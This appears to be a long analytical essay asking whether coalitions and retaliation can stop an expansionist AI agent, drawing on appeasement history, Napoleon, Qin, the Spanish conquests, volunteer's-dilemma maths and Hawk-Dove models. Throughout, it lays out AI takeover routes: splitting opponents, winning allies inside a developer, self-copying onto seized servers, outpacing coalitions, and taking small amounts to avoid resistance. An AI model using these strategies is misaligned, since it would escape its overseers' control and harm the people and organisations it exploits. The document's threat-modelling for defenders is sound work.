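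Companies have factions too, and a developer's security team may want to withdraw an agent that its sales team has promised to customers. A government that taxes the agent's profits may be just as divided. An expansionist agent that makes itself useful to one faction can gain a defender inside the organisation that was supposed to stop it.

### Britain and France, 1936 to 1939

In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a German border region where treaties barred German troops. The French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead, but neither country used force. Hitler annexed Austria two years later and then demanded the border regions of Czechoslovakia. Britain and France agreed to this at Munich in September 1938. Within six months he had taken most of the rest of the country, including one of Europe's largest arms factories.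 Britain and France declared war only after he invaded Poland in September 1939.

Christensen and Snyder, drawing on the historian Williamson Murray, show how much worse the odds had become for France in the year after Munich:

| | September 1938 | September 1939 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German divisions free to face France | 8 | 35 (7 of them first-line) |
| Bunkers in Germany's western defences | 517 | 11,283 |
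| Czechoslovak divisions available against Germany | 34 | 0 |
| British help for France in a war | None offered | A force expected after about six months |

France refused to fight on the terms in the first column and accepted those in the second. Christensen and Snyder attribute the reversal to the difference shown in the last row. French leaders thought they would lose a long war alone but could win a defensive one with Britain's full support, so they wanted to shift part of the burden to Britain. They preferred not to extend the Maginot Line, their chain of border forts, along the Belgian frontier, because a complete line might have encouraged Britain to leave the defence to France. Britain hoped a small contribution would be enough to keep France fighting.

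Belief in the strength of defence made waiting look reasonable, but some of that belief was feigned. During the Munich crisis the French army chief, Maurice Gamelin, warned French politicians that attacking Germany's western fortifications would be "a modernized Somme", but he told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that a joint attack would surely succeed. Christensen and Snyder accept that the French often used their estimates of defensive strength as an excuse for a policy they already preferred. This weakens their theory somewhat, because states that already want to wait can usually find a justification for it.

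Schweller's account starts with domestic politics. British leaders eventually agreed that Germany was a threat but disagreed about what to do. One side wanted more active appeasement, while Winston Churchill's side wanted an alliance with France and the Soviet Union. After the Depression, voters wanted social programmes more than weapons, and the government feared unrest if it ignored them. French governments rarely lasted long. Some French leaders thought Hitler was bluffing, some thought only the threat of war would stop him, and some would have let him have Eastern Europe in exchange for peace in the West. Schweller's account of why preparing was so hard is compatible with Christensen and Snyder's account of why waiting looked safe.

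Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, dispute the usual picture of British appeasement, arguing that Britain's leaders understood the Nazi threat and never expected concessions to prevent war for good. By 1936 these leaders thought that Germany was ahead militarily, but that British rearmament would reverse this by the end of the decade. They made concessions to postpone the war until then. On this reading, Britain had begun to balance by rearming while it appeared to be giving in.

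The table suggests that delay was a poor strategy on land, where Germany gained far more from the extra year than France did. In the air, the delay probably helped Britain. After Munich, Chamberlain shifted spending from bombers to fighters, and by mid-1939 he believed that a German air attack would probably fail. He was then readier to guarantee Poland. Strong defences can therefore make a state more willing to confront an aggressor if they are its own, but more willing to wait if they are an ally's.

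Delaying a confrontation works only if the defender gains strength faster than the expansionist. Suppose the defender has 60 units of strength and the expansionist has 100. If the defender grows by 20% a year and the expansionist by 5%, the defender catches up in just under four years. If both grow by 20%, it never does. People who put off confronting an AI agent while they improve their defences are also relying on gaining strength faster than it does, and an AI agent may grow much faster than an army.

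Delay also weakens deterrence, even when it is deliberate. When Britain was buying time, it looked to Germany's leaders much as if it had given up, and an expansionist that can't tell the difference has no reason to hold back.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Each of the threatened powers hoped that another would carry most of the burden. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed the same temptation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), using a simple game in which several onlookers would all benefit if one of them acted. Each would accept the burden of acting if nobody else would, but would rather someone else did.

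The earlier example of ten companies, each with $3 million to lose from a rival's growing agent, becomes a volunteer's dilemma if the lawsuit costs $600,000 instead of $5 million. Any of them would then sue if it were sure the others wouldn't.

Let *n* be the number of onlookers, *b* the benefit to each if anyone acts, and *c* the loss to each one who acts, with *c* smaller than *b*. If the onlookers can't coordinate, they may all choose at random, each holding back with the same probability *q*. This is a *symmetric mixed equilibrium* if no onlooker could do better by choosing differently while the others still hold back with probability *q*.

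An onlooker who acts is sure to get *b* − *c*. One who holds back gets *b* unless all the other *n* − 1 hold back too, which happens with probability *q*^(*n* − 1). Onlookers will choose at random only if the two options are equally good:

*b* − *c* = *b* × (1 − *q*^(*n* − 1)).

It follows that *q*^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*b*, so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)). Nobody acts if all *n* hold back, and the chance of that is

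*q*^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

For the companies, *c*/*b* is 0.2. The last column shows what happens if acting costs 80% of the benefit instead.

| Onlookers | Chance that any one holds back (*c*/*b* = 0.2) | Chance that nobody acts (*c*/*b* = 0.2) | Chance that nobody acts (*c*/*b* = 0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 64% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% | 72% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% | 78% |
| 100 | 98% | 20% | 80% |

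With more onlookers, each relies more on the others, so it becomes more likely that nobody acts. But however large the group, the chance that nobody acts never rises above *c*/*b*, the cost of acting divided by the benefit each onlooker gets if someone acts. Cutting the cost of acting therefore lowers that chance much more than cutting the number of onlookers from 100 to 10.

The companies gain nothing on average by hoping to free-ride. In equilibrium each can expect $2.4 million, the same as if it sued for certain. If they drew lots to decide which one sues, one company would always sue and each could expect $2.94 million.

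The formula assumes that the onlookers are alike, know the costs and benefits, and choose only once, all at the same time. Real companies can wait a month to see whether anyone else sues. If nobody acts at first, someone may still act later. That delay matters little if the danger stays the same, but a great deal if it compounds.

Another assumption of the volunteer's dilemma is that one volunteer is enough. In that game, a company would sue if it knew that nobody else would. But France in 1938 thought that it couldn't win alone. If success takes two, each has good reason to do nothing as long as it expects the other to do nothing, so both can go on doing nothing.

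Volunteers may also be able to share the work. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models a case where the burden on each volunteer falls steeply as more join. If that burden is light enough, a larger group can be more likely to succeed. Companies that could pool evidence and lawyers might be in this position.

People don't follow the equilibrium closely. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had people play the game once, in groups of three to about 100. The equilibrium implies that people will volunteer less as the group grows and as the cost of volunteering rises. In the experiment, willingness to volunteer did not move in one direction as groups grew, and a higher cost reduced it only in the smallest groups. This favors large groups, because if each onlooker independently had even a 20% chance of acting, the chance that nobody acted would be about 11% with ten onlookers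 and almost zero with 100. But a laboratory volunteer gives up only a small sum of money, much less than suing a powerful company or going to war would require.

### When one onlooker has more at stake

When the stakes are unequal, the random solution oddly has the company with more to lose act less often. Suppose acting costs $2 million, and that it would save a large company $10 million and a small one $4 million. The large company is willing to choose at random only if the small one holds back 20% of the time, and the small company only if the large one holds back 50% of the time. In practice, both would probably expect the large company to act, and the small one would leave it to do so.

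Sometimes it is clear who will act. Suppose the lawsuit again costs $5 million, and nine of the ten companies would lose $3 million each while the tenth would lose $20 million. The tenth knows that none of the others will sue alone, so it sues, and they benefit without paying.

Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser found a similar pattern among allies in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). If defence protects every member of an alliance, the largest member has the most to gain from it and buys the most. The smaller members get that protection free and have little reason to add to it. In NATO in 1964, members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence. On this account, the United States could pay more than its share without being more generous than its allies.

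A dominant member solves only part of the problem, because it stops when it would spend more on further effort than it would gain. Suppose the tenth company could take another legal step for $5 million, which would save it $4 million and the other nine $600,000 each. The step would save the group $9.4 million, but the company won't take it unless the others contribute.

The party with the most at stake in an AI agent's expansion may not want to stop it. A developer has a great deal to lose if its agent gets out of control, but until then it may profit more than anyone from the agent's growth. A company that the agent has attacked has a clearer motive to stop it. But once the company has driven the agent out of its own systems, most of what it stood to lose is safe, even if the agent is still running elsewhere.

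## How often coalitions have stopped a rising power

The slow response to Hitler is only one case, and it is famous partly because it went so badly. A fair estimate of how often coalitions punish expansion has to cover many rising powers, including those that met little resistance. Two research projects have attempted such an estimate for states, and their results support different answers.

### Armies provoke coalitions and navies attract allies

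In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) examine whether great powers ally against the strongest among them. They cover the five centuries since 1495 and treat Europe, where armies mattered most, separately from the global maritime system, where power rested on navies and trade. They measure dominance by the concentration of military power, so a state with half of the great powers' soldiers, for example, is more dominant than one with a quarter. They compare dominance with how often the other great powers allied against the leader, how large those coalitions were, and how often states joined the leader instead.

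Coalitions often formed against Europe's leading land power. An earlier paper, Levy and Thompson's *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), finds that great powers systematically opposed leading land powers that were close to *hegemony*, or domination of the whole system, but not weaker ones. Coalitions against the leading naval power were fewer and smaller the more it dominated, and great powers allied with it more often than against it.

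The article's explanation, quoted at length in the blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), is that states fear losing their territory and government above all. A large army next door can take both, whereas a navy mostly protects trade. The state that owns the navy also tends to be rich and to provide things others want, such as safe shipping lanes. Other states may resent its terms of trade, but they fear invasion far more.

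In the earlier example of two AI agents, the lawful buyer of data centres looks more like a sea power than a land power. If the pattern carries over, its customers would be more likely to side with it as it grew. The hospital hacker looks more like a land power, but the European record suggests that even land powers face reliable opposition only when they are close to dominating everyone.

These results don't measure how often coalitions succeed, because a coalition that formed and lost still counts as balancing. They may also miss deterrence altogether, since a ruler who stayed at home for fear of a coalition leaves nothing to count. States without fleets may have put up with British sea power because they couldn't challenge it, rather than because they didn't mind it. The study also covers only great powers. Britain seldom threatened their territory, but its East India Company conquered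 most of India.

### Systems in which one power won

Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) argue in *The Balance of Power in World History* that balance-of-power theory came from modern European history, so more European evidence cannot show that it holds elsewhere. Their eight case studies cover other places and periods, including the ancient Middle East during Assyria's rise, the Mediterranean during Rome's, ancient India and China, and the Americas before and after the Spanish arrived.

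They count an action as balancing only if it aims to check a state that could dominate the whole system. They call a system hierarchical if one state dominates most of it politically and militarily. In their cases, the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance", so they also looked at whether states had tried to balance and failed.

In an article published the same year, Wohlforth, Little, Kaufman and six colleagues concluded that hegemony is likely when the rising power can govern its conquests well enough to grow stronger from them and no new great powers enter from outside.

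The choice of cases is one weakness, since several of these systems are well known precisely because an empire conquered them. The nine researchers answered that this doesn't matter, because they were testing a universal claim and a single counterexample would refute it. That is a good reply to Waltz, but it means their cases can't show how often coalitions stop a rising power. The outcome also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Rome dominated the Mediterranean but never conquered Parthia, its rival to the east. Finally, the strict definition of balancing may exclude a city that fought Assyria only to save itself, although its resistance would still have made expansion harder.

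In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) reviewed four books and found strong evidence that balance is not the normal condition of international politics. Nexon recommends studying balancing, which states do, separately from balances of power, which may or may not result. In a blog post on the review, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), Nexon adds that a weak version of the theory can survive only by separating the two. Evidence of balancing is enough for the penalty argument if the aim is to make expansion less profitable, but if the aim is to keep an expansionist from winning, the argument needs evidence that expansionists were in fact stopped.

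### Napoleon's enemies got seven attempts

France fought seven coalitions between 1792 and 1815 and came out ahead against the first five. The earliest formed before Napoleon took power. Once he was in power, his enemies repeatedly fought him separately. In 1805 Austria advanced before its Russian allies could reach it, and Napoleon trapped an Austrian army at Ulm before beating both allies at Austerlitz. Prussia stayed out of that war but challenged him the following year, when the Russians were again too far away to help, and lost most of its army within weeks. When Austria tried again in 1809, Prussia remained neutral and Russia was officially allied with France.

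For a time, each of Napoleon's victories made the next one easier. He took money from Prussia and soldiers from the smaller German states, and only about half of the roughly 600,000 men he sent into Russia in 1812 were French. The loss of most of that army let Prussia change sides early in 1813, and Austria followed in August. The allies agreed to avoid battle with Napoleon himself and attack his marshals until they could combine their armies, which they did at Leipzig that October. In March 1814 Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia each promised 150,000 men and ruled out a separate peace. Napoleon abdicated a month later, and the seventh coalition defeated him for the last time at Waterloo in 1815.

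Coalitions against Napoleon could lose five times and try again because most of their members survived. Geography kept two of them in the war, since Russia had room to retreat and the sea protected Britain. *By Land or by Sea* (2025) describes how Britain grew rich from trade while its rivals on the continent ruined one another militarily. Britain spent some of that money on its allies' armies. Napoleon also left beaten governments in place. Prussia lost about half its territory in 1807 but kept its king and a small army, which it then reformed.

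The final penalty fell mainly on Napoleon. France remained a great power, with borders close to those of 1790. His fate did not end attempts to dominate Europe, and Germany tried to do so in the following century.

### Qin and its divided neighbours

In China's Warring States period, which ended in 221 BCE, coalitions at first did fairly well against rising powers. When the state of Wei attacked its neighbours in the fourth century BCE, the state of Qi came to their aid and defeated Wei twice. In 284 BCE a coalition overran most of Qi, which had itself grown too strong. *Balancing in Ancient China*, by Qi Haixia, examines why states that had stopped Wei and Qi could not stop Qin, which conquered all six of its main rivals.

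Internal reform was part of the reason. From 356 BCE the Qin minister Shang Yang gave soldiers rank and land for success in battle, registered households for tax and conscription, and replaced hereditary lords with appointed officials. Qin could then draw grain and recruits from the land it conquered. In 316 BCE it took Sichuan, a fertile region that its main rivals could not easily reach. Mountains and a fortified pass protected Qin's heartland.

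Qin was also very good at breaking up coalitions. According to the ancient histories, a Qin envoy promised the state of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* was about 400 metres) if it abandoned its alliance with Qi. Chu did so, and the envoy then said he had promised six. In 247 BCE a prince of Wei led five states to victory over Qin. Qin responded by paying people to spread rumours that the prince wanted the throne, and the king of Wei, his half-brother, dismissed him.

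Victoria Hui, a political scientist who compares ancient China with early modern Europe, emphasises such wedge strategies. According to Kaufman and colleagues' summary of Hui's argument, these strategies also work inside a rival state, where the expansionist can bribe officials or set factions against each other. Between 230 and 221 BCE Qin conquered its six rivals one after another. Qi, the farthest away, had accepted Qin's gifts and helped none of the others, and it fell last. The new empire collapsed within 15 years, but by then it had already eliminated all six states.

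### The Spanish conquests as a precedent for AI takeover

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Aztec empire could raise far larger armies, but the most important of its enemies, the independent state of Tlaxcala, first fought Cortés and then allied with him. In 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, killing hundreds, and the survivors recovered in Tlaxcala. When Cortés returned to besiege the city in 1521, most of his army was indigenous. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men, just after an Inca civil war, and also found allies among peoples the Incas had conquered.

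From Tlaxcala's point of view, allying with a few hundred Spaniards was a useful way to balance against the Aztecs, the nearby power that threatened it. Kaufman and colleagues describe how efforts to balance an old hegemon can open the way for a new one, especially when the newcomer's home is far away. Governments or companies might make the same mistake by giving an AI agent more resources so that it can help them against a human rival.

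Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, used these conquests in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo argued that a small group with modest advantages in technology and cunning can take over a region far richer and more populous than itself. By analogy, an AI might not need to be vastly more capable than humanity, because it could win by exploiting divisions among people.

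An obvious objection is that disease helped the Spaniards. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the Aztec ruler who had driven them out. Kokotajlo answers that Afonso had no such help. But Afonso took ports and trade routes and left the large inland empires of Asia standing, so his case supports a weaker conclusion.

Historians such as Matthew Restall also stress how much of the fighting indigenous allies did, for reasons of their own. That makes the Spaniards look less formidable, but it helps Kokotajlo's argument in one way, because an agent that can recruit allies needs less strength itself. The examples are all successes, however, so they show that a small newcomer can win against divided opponents but not how often it does. They omit failures such as Pánfilo de Narváez's march into Florida in 1528, which four of roughly 300 men survived.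 The conquistadors also had ships bringing men, horses and weapons from an empire overseas, whereas an AI agent acting against its developer's wishes would have no home country to supply it.

### A race between conquest and coalition

In all three cases, opponents had a limited time to combine. A simple model shows what sets the limit. Suppose there are seven states, each with a strength of 1, and one of them conquers the others in turn, keeping a share *k* of each victim's strength. After *m* conquests it has a strength of 1 + *km*, and the states still standing have 6 − *m* between them. It outweighs all of them together once

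*m* > 5 / (1 + *k*).

The last column of the table adds an outside power with a strength of 2, which joins the defenders from the start.

| Share of a victim's strength kept (*k*) | Conquests needed to outweigh the rest | With an outside power against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 3 | 4 |
| 50% | 4 | 5 |
| 25% | 5 | 6 |
| 0% | Never | Never |

The defenders do not need to hurry if conquests add nothing to the expansionist's strength, but if the expansionist gains the full strength of each state it conquers, they must unite before the third state falls. These figures also assume that every remaining state joins the coalition. If only half of the remaining strength joins and there is no outside power, an expansionist that gains the full strength of each state it conquers needs only two conquests before the coalition can no longer stop it.

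Qin resembles the top row more than Napoleon does, because Qin governed the territory it took, while many of Napoleon's conscripts and allies deserted him once he was losing. Outside powers can help either side. Russia and Britain, on the edges of Europe, helped to defeat Napoleon, but in Mexico the outsider was the expanding power.

Speed matters even more when an expansionist can grow without conquering anyone. Suppose a coalition would be 100 times as strong as an AI agent, but the agent doubles its strength every month while the coalition's stays the same. The agent would overtake the coalition in less than seven months. By comparison, Austria took about eight months to join the war against Napoleon after his army left Russia. Making the coalition ten times stronger would delay the point of overtaking by only a little over three months, while slowing the agent's growth to one doubling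 every two months would delay it by more than six.

### Where AI agents differ from states

Copying makes an expansionist agent more dangerous than a conquering state of the same size. Qin needed decades of reform before it could make good use of conquered land, and people with a strong local identity often rebel against an empire. Servers have no such loyalties, and an agent that seizes one could start a copy of itself there within hours, with the same skills and probably the same goals. Its *k* may therefore be close to 100% for as long as it controls the machine. It could also make separate offers to thousands of potential opponents at once, which Qin's envoys could not do. Distance would not protect its opponents as it protected Britain and Russia.

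But copies also share weaknesses. A method that detects one may detect them all, and a developer may be able to withdraw every copy under its control on the same day. Defenders can use AI systems too, so their strength need not stay fixed as it does in the example above.

The defenders' biggest advantage over past coalitions is that most AI agents run on computers that somebody else owns. Napoleon's enemies had to destroy his army, but the owner of a data centre can cut off an agent's power without forming a coalition. At that stage the historical record is too pessimistic a guide, provided that the owner knows what the agent is doing and wants to stop it. The record becomes more relevant once copies are running on machines that belong to many owners in several countries, because removing them all then requires cooperation. Napoleon's opponents took more than twenty years of war to firmly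 promise to fight together, so owners facing a fast-growing agent would need to have agreed beforehand on when to shut it down.

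## Fighting back in evolutionary models of aggression

A coalition needs its members to agree, but the victim of an attack can fight back alone. Biologists have worked out when this is enough to keep aggression rare. Their models are relevant to the selection version of the penalty argument because strategies that do better become more common without the animals needing any foresight.

This work began as an attempt to explain why animals hold back in fights. In many snake species, males wrestle over mates without using their fangs. Arabian oryx horns point so far backwards that males have to kneel to fight. Biologists usually explained such habits as good for the species, but a snake that bit its rivals would seem likely to win more mates and leave more offspring. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, looked for reasons why restraint would benefit the individual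 animal.

They were looking for an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS, which is a strategy that no rare alternative can beat once nearly everyone uses it. Let *E*(X, Y) be the average payoff to X from meeting Y. Strategy I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of these holds:

- *E*(I, I) > *E*(J, I), so J does worse than I in a population of I.
- *E*(I, I) = *E*(J, I) and *E*(I, J) > *E*(J, J), so J ties with I at first but does worse once J becomes common enough to meet itself.

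When a game has more than one evolutionarily stable strategy, the population's starting mix determines which one it reaches (Maynard Smith, 1974, *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*).

### Hawks and Doves

In the *Hawk-Dove game*, two equally strong animals compete for a prize worth *V*. A Hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury, which reduces its payoff by *C*. A Dove only displays, and gives way if its opponent fights. Among AI agents, a Hawk would be an expansionist agent that takes resources by force, and a Dove would be a bounded agent that gives them up. The numbers below are for *V* = 4 and *C* = 8.

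| Payoff to | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawk | (*V* − *C*)/2 = −2 | *V* = 4 |
| Dove | 0 | *V*/2 = 2 |

If the prize is worth more than an injury costs, Hawks do better against every opponent and take over. If *C* is greater than *V*, neither strategy can take over. A lone Hawk among Doves earns 4 while they earn 2, and a lone Dove among Hawks earns 0 while they earn −2. The mix settles where both strategies earn the same. If *h* is the share of Hawks, that happens when

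*h*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *h*)*V* = (1 − *h*)*V*/2,

which gives *h* = *V*/*C*. In the example, half the population are Hawks and everyone earns 1 on average, although a population of Doves would earn 2.

The risk of injury therefore limits aggression without eliminating it. Even if an injury lowered fitness by 40, one animal in ten would still be a Hawk. Hawks risk injury only when they meet other Hawks, which happens less often as Hawks become rarer.

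### Retaliators, Bullies and probers

Maynard Smith and Price added strategies that respond to what the opponent does. They called the Dove a "Mouse", and their full list was:

- *Dove* never attacks and retreats at once if attacked.
- *Hawk* always attacks.
- *Bully* attacks, but backs down if its opponent fights back.
- *Retaliator* is peaceful until attacked and then fights back.
- *Prober-Retaliator* behaves like a Retaliator but occasionally attacks a peaceful opponent. It keeps attacking if the opponent doesn't resist, and stops if it does.

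They simulated 2,000 contests for each of the 15 possible pairings. An animal gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for a serious injury. Each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which otherwise lost 2 points. Animals that escaped serious injury gained up to 20 points for a short contest. The table shows the average payoff to the strategy on the left against the opponent at the top.

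| | Dove | Retaliator | Prober-Retaliator | Bully | Hawk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dove | 29.0 | 29.0 | 17.2 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | 29.0 | 23.1 | 57.1 | −22.3 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 56.7 | 26.9 | 21.9 | 59.4 | −20.1 |
| Bully | 80.0 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 41.5 | 4.9 |
| Hawk | 80.0 | −18.1 | −18.9 | 74.6 | −19.5 |

In a population of Retaliators, a rare Hawk loses 18.1 points per contest while everyone else gains 29. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that such a population would consist mainly of Retaliators or Prober-Retaliators. Restraint can therefore benefit individuals, provided they are also ready to fight.

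The result holds under moderate changes to the numbers but not extreme ones. If a single dangerous move injured its target 90% of the time, striking first would win and Hawk would be an ESS. Hawk would also be an ESS if the penalty for retreating were as large as the penalty for injury, as it would be for an animal that fights only one battle in its life. An AI agent that expects its developer to delete it after the current task may be in that position. For a long-lived animal with many chances to mate, the penalty for injury might be 500 points instead of 100, and selection would favour caution even more strongly.

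The Hawk column gives less support to the idea that visible expansion provokes resistance. The best response to a Hawk is to play Dove, so an animal that can recognise a Hawk should retreat. Maynard Smith and Price suggest that an animal may even benefit from being violent in a way that others can recognise and cannot fake. Male elephants periodically enter a state called musth, in which dark fluid runs down their faces, and other elephants avoid them. An agent that everyone knew would never back down might likewise meet less opposition than one that might back down.

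*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) reports a correction by Gale and Eaves (1975) that retaliation is not the only stable outcome of this game, because a mixture of Hawks and Bullies is also stable. The payoffs in the table confirm this. With 58% Hawks and 42% Bullies, both earn about 20.4 per contest. A rare Dove would earn 19.5, a Prober-Retaliator 13.6 and a Retaliator 11.4, so none can spread. If the rest of the population kept the same mix, Retaliators would have to make up about 35% of the total before they earned more than Bullies, so fighting back can preserve a peaceful population, but a few Retaliators cannot create one.

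### How a long peace wears away

Doves and Retaliators also tie in the table, earning 29.0 against each other and against their own kind, because they behave identically until somebody attacks. Retaliator therefore narrowly fails the formal definition of an ESS. Zeeman, in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, calls it a weak attractor. Small changes that remove such ties can make it a proper attractor, but the Hawk-Bully mixture then appears as a competing attractor.

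While the tie lasts, doves may become more common by chance, and nothing pushes their numbers back down. Similarly, a company that closes its security team after ten years without an attack looks no worse off.

A game with only Hawks, Doves and Retaliators shows how far this can go. Retaliators earn (*V* − *C*)/2 against Hawks and *V*/2 against everyone else. Suppose a share *r* of the population are Retaliators, the rest are Doves, and a single Hawk arrives. The residents earn *V*/2, and the Hawk earns more than that if

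*r*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *r*)*V* > *V*/2,

which simplifies to

*r* < *V*/(*V* + *C*).

With *V* = 4 and *C* = 8, Hawks can invade once Retaliators make up less than a third of the population. Populations with 30% and 40% Retaliators look equally peaceful, but Hawks can invade only the first.

Failed attacks by Hawks speed the replacement of Retaliators by Doves when the average payoff from a fight is negative. A Dove that meets a Hawk earns 0, but a Retaliator earns −2. If one opponent in every hundred is a Hawk, Doves average 1.98 and Retaliators 1.96, because Doves free-ride on the Retaliators' willingness to fight. If agents are copied in proportion to their payoffs, Retaliators fall from 90% of the residents to a third in about 285 rounds. Staying ready to fight may also lower a Retaliator's payoff in peacetime, as the expense of a security team would. If it lowers the payoff by 5%, the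 same decline takes only 57 rounds, even without any attacks.

Once Hawks invade, the population in this simple game cannot return to Retaliators. In the example, it moves towards half Hawks and half Doves, each earning 1, where a rare Retaliator would earn 0. Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981), in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, found that a return is possible in the five-strategy game. Doves drift into a population of Retaliators, aggressors invade, and the population may then cycle back to Retaliators. But such a recovery would be little comfort if the aggressors did permanent damage on the way.

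### Probes and mistakes

Occasional testing can stop the drift early. In the 1973 simulation, Prober-Retaliators start to replace Retaliators once Doves exceed 7% of the population. By the same payoffs, Bullies can invade at about 25% Doves and Hawks at about 48%, so probers spread first. Against a Prober-Retaliator, a Dove scores 17.2 and a Retaliator 23.1, so readiness to fight becomes an advantage again. Similarly, a company that hires people to attack its own systems learns which of its defences still work.

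An AI agent's small mistakes can also favor owners who fight back, even if the agent never meant to test them. For example, it might take servers it has no right to and return them as soon as someone objects. Owners who object get their servers back, so they do better than owners who don't.

Retaliation works only if enough intruders give in. With *V* = 4 and *C* = 8, a Retaliator that resists earns 2 if the intruder gives in and shares, but loses 2 on average if the intruder fights on. A Dove earns 0 in both cases, so Retaliators do better than Doves only if more than half of intruders give in.

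Mistakes have the opposite effect in Kleshnina, Filar and colleagues' *Evolutionary games under incompetence* (2017). The model's animals sometimes carry out a different strategy from the one they chose, and an animal that attacks by mistake doesn't back down when its opponent resists. When such mistakes are fairly uncommon, Doves outcompete Retaliators and the population settles into a mixture of Hawks and Doves. When mistakes are very common, Hawks take over the population. The error rates are invented, but the result shows that minor incidents strengthen a defence only if it is worthwhile to fight back in them.

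### How well the models fit expansionist agents

Contests in these models are between equally strong animals, and winning one doesn't help with the next. An expansionist agent could use what it wins to become stronger, which hurts restraint. Let *w* be a Hawk's chance of winning a fight with a Retaliator. It can then invade if

*r* < *V*/[2(1 − *w*)(*V* + *C*)].

| Hawk's chance of winning | Retaliators needed to keep Hawks out (*V* = 4, *C* = 8) |
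| --- | --- |
| 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 42% |
| 75% | 67% |
| 83% | 100% |

A Hawk that wins more than five fights in six can invade even if everyone fights back. It may also have to fight less often as it grows. Maynard Smith and Parker show that when both sides know who is stronger and the harm from an injury outweighs the value of the prize, it is stable for the stronger to fight and the weaker to retreat. Retaliation therefore works best while the agent is still small, and the agent grows each time it robs a Dove.

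Some resources, such as unguarded data or computing power that a company has forgotten it is renting, have no owner to fight for them, which also weakens the incentive for restraint. A Hawk can take them without a fight, just as it can take a Dove's resources. If half of an agent's opportunities are unowned and 60% of owners are Retaliators, the agent meets resistance only 30% of the time, which is below the one-third threshold. If more than two thirds are unowned, it can expand profitably even when every owner retaliates. Retaliation alone cannot fix this, but a third party might punish the taker on everyone's behalf.

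Aggression can become rarer in larger groups and still deprive the peaceful members of most of them. *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games* (2017) extends the game beyond pairs. One Hawk wins the prize, the other Hawks in the group are each injured, and Doves share the prize only if no Hawk is present. When the prize is worth *V* = 4 and an injury subtracts *C* = 8, the stable share of Hawks falls from 50% in pairs to about 18% in groups of five and 9% in groups of ten. But about 60% of the groups of ten still contain at least one Hawk, which is enough to leave the Doves with nothing.

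Retaliation is also more powerful in larger groups if every Retaliator joins the fight. Suppose they all do, and a Hawk facing *k* of them wins with probability 1/(*k* + 1). Retaliators then need to be only about 16% of the population to keep Hawks out of groups of five, and about 8% for groups of ten. But an agent that takes a little from each of a thousand owners may not provoke any of them, and then a larger group helps the agent.

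Developers copy AI agents, whereas animals inherit their strategies. The model can still apply, since Zeeman notes that payoffs can represent rewards that lead to social adaptation as well as offspring. The biggest change is to *C*, the cost of an injury. If a developer replaces a defeated copy within minutes, *C* might be only 1, and Retaliators would have to make up 80% of the population to keep Hawks out. If one defeat led the developer to withdraw every copy of the model, *C* might be 96, and 4% would be enough. Whether copying helps or hurts restraint therefore depends on how developers respond to defeats.

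Developers can also change a population much faster than breeding can. One update could remove the readiness to retaliate from thousands of agents and take a population past the threshold in a day. But a developer could restore it just as quickly, even among Hawks, where rare Retaliators could not spread on their own. This assumes that language-model agents will fight back if asked, which experiments would need to test.

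### Owners fight, intruders yield

Ownership can also lead to restraint. A *Bourgeois* animal acts as a Hawk when it holds the prize and as a Dove when it is the intruder. Two Bourgeois animals never fight, because one always gives way. If each is the owner half the time, each averages *V*/2, or 2 in the running example.

A Hawk in a Bourgeois population gets 4 when it is the owner but averages −2 when it attacks an owner, so it averages 1 overall. A Dove also averages 1, since it gets 2 as an owner and nothing as an intruder. Doves therefore cannot drift into a Bourgeois population the way they can into a population of Retaliators, where they do as well as the Retaliators until someone attacks. Respecting ownership requires owners to defend what they have, and an owner that fails to do so does worse even when there are no Hawks.

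The rule that owners fight and intruders yield can work even if owners are no stronger than intruders and value the prize no more. Maynard Smith compares it to tossing a coin to avoid a fight. Something like it occurs among dung flies. When a male attacks another that is already mounted on a female, the male in possession usually wins within seconds. The opposite rule can also be stable in theory. Either rule depends on both sides knowing who the owner is, and fights become more common when that is unclear.

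Respect for ownership can break down among those who own nothing. *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* (Grafen, 1987) argues that when reproduction depends heavily on winning contests, selection will not favour individuals that respect a rule under which they always lose. An AI agent that arrives after others have claimed all the computing power would have little reason to respect their claims.

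The Bourgeois rule restrains only agents that take what others hold. An expansionist agent that bought its servers, or claimed unused ones before anyone else, would count as their owner. Everyone who followed the rule would then leave its holdings alone, however large they became.

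## Punishing on behalf of others and who pays for it

Suppose an expansionist agent takes $100 worth of computing time from each of 10,000 companies. It gains $1 million, but a company that spends $2,000 to prevent its own loss ends up $1,900 worse off than one that accepts the loss. A company that fought back every time, like the Retaliators in the animal models, would fall behind its competitors.

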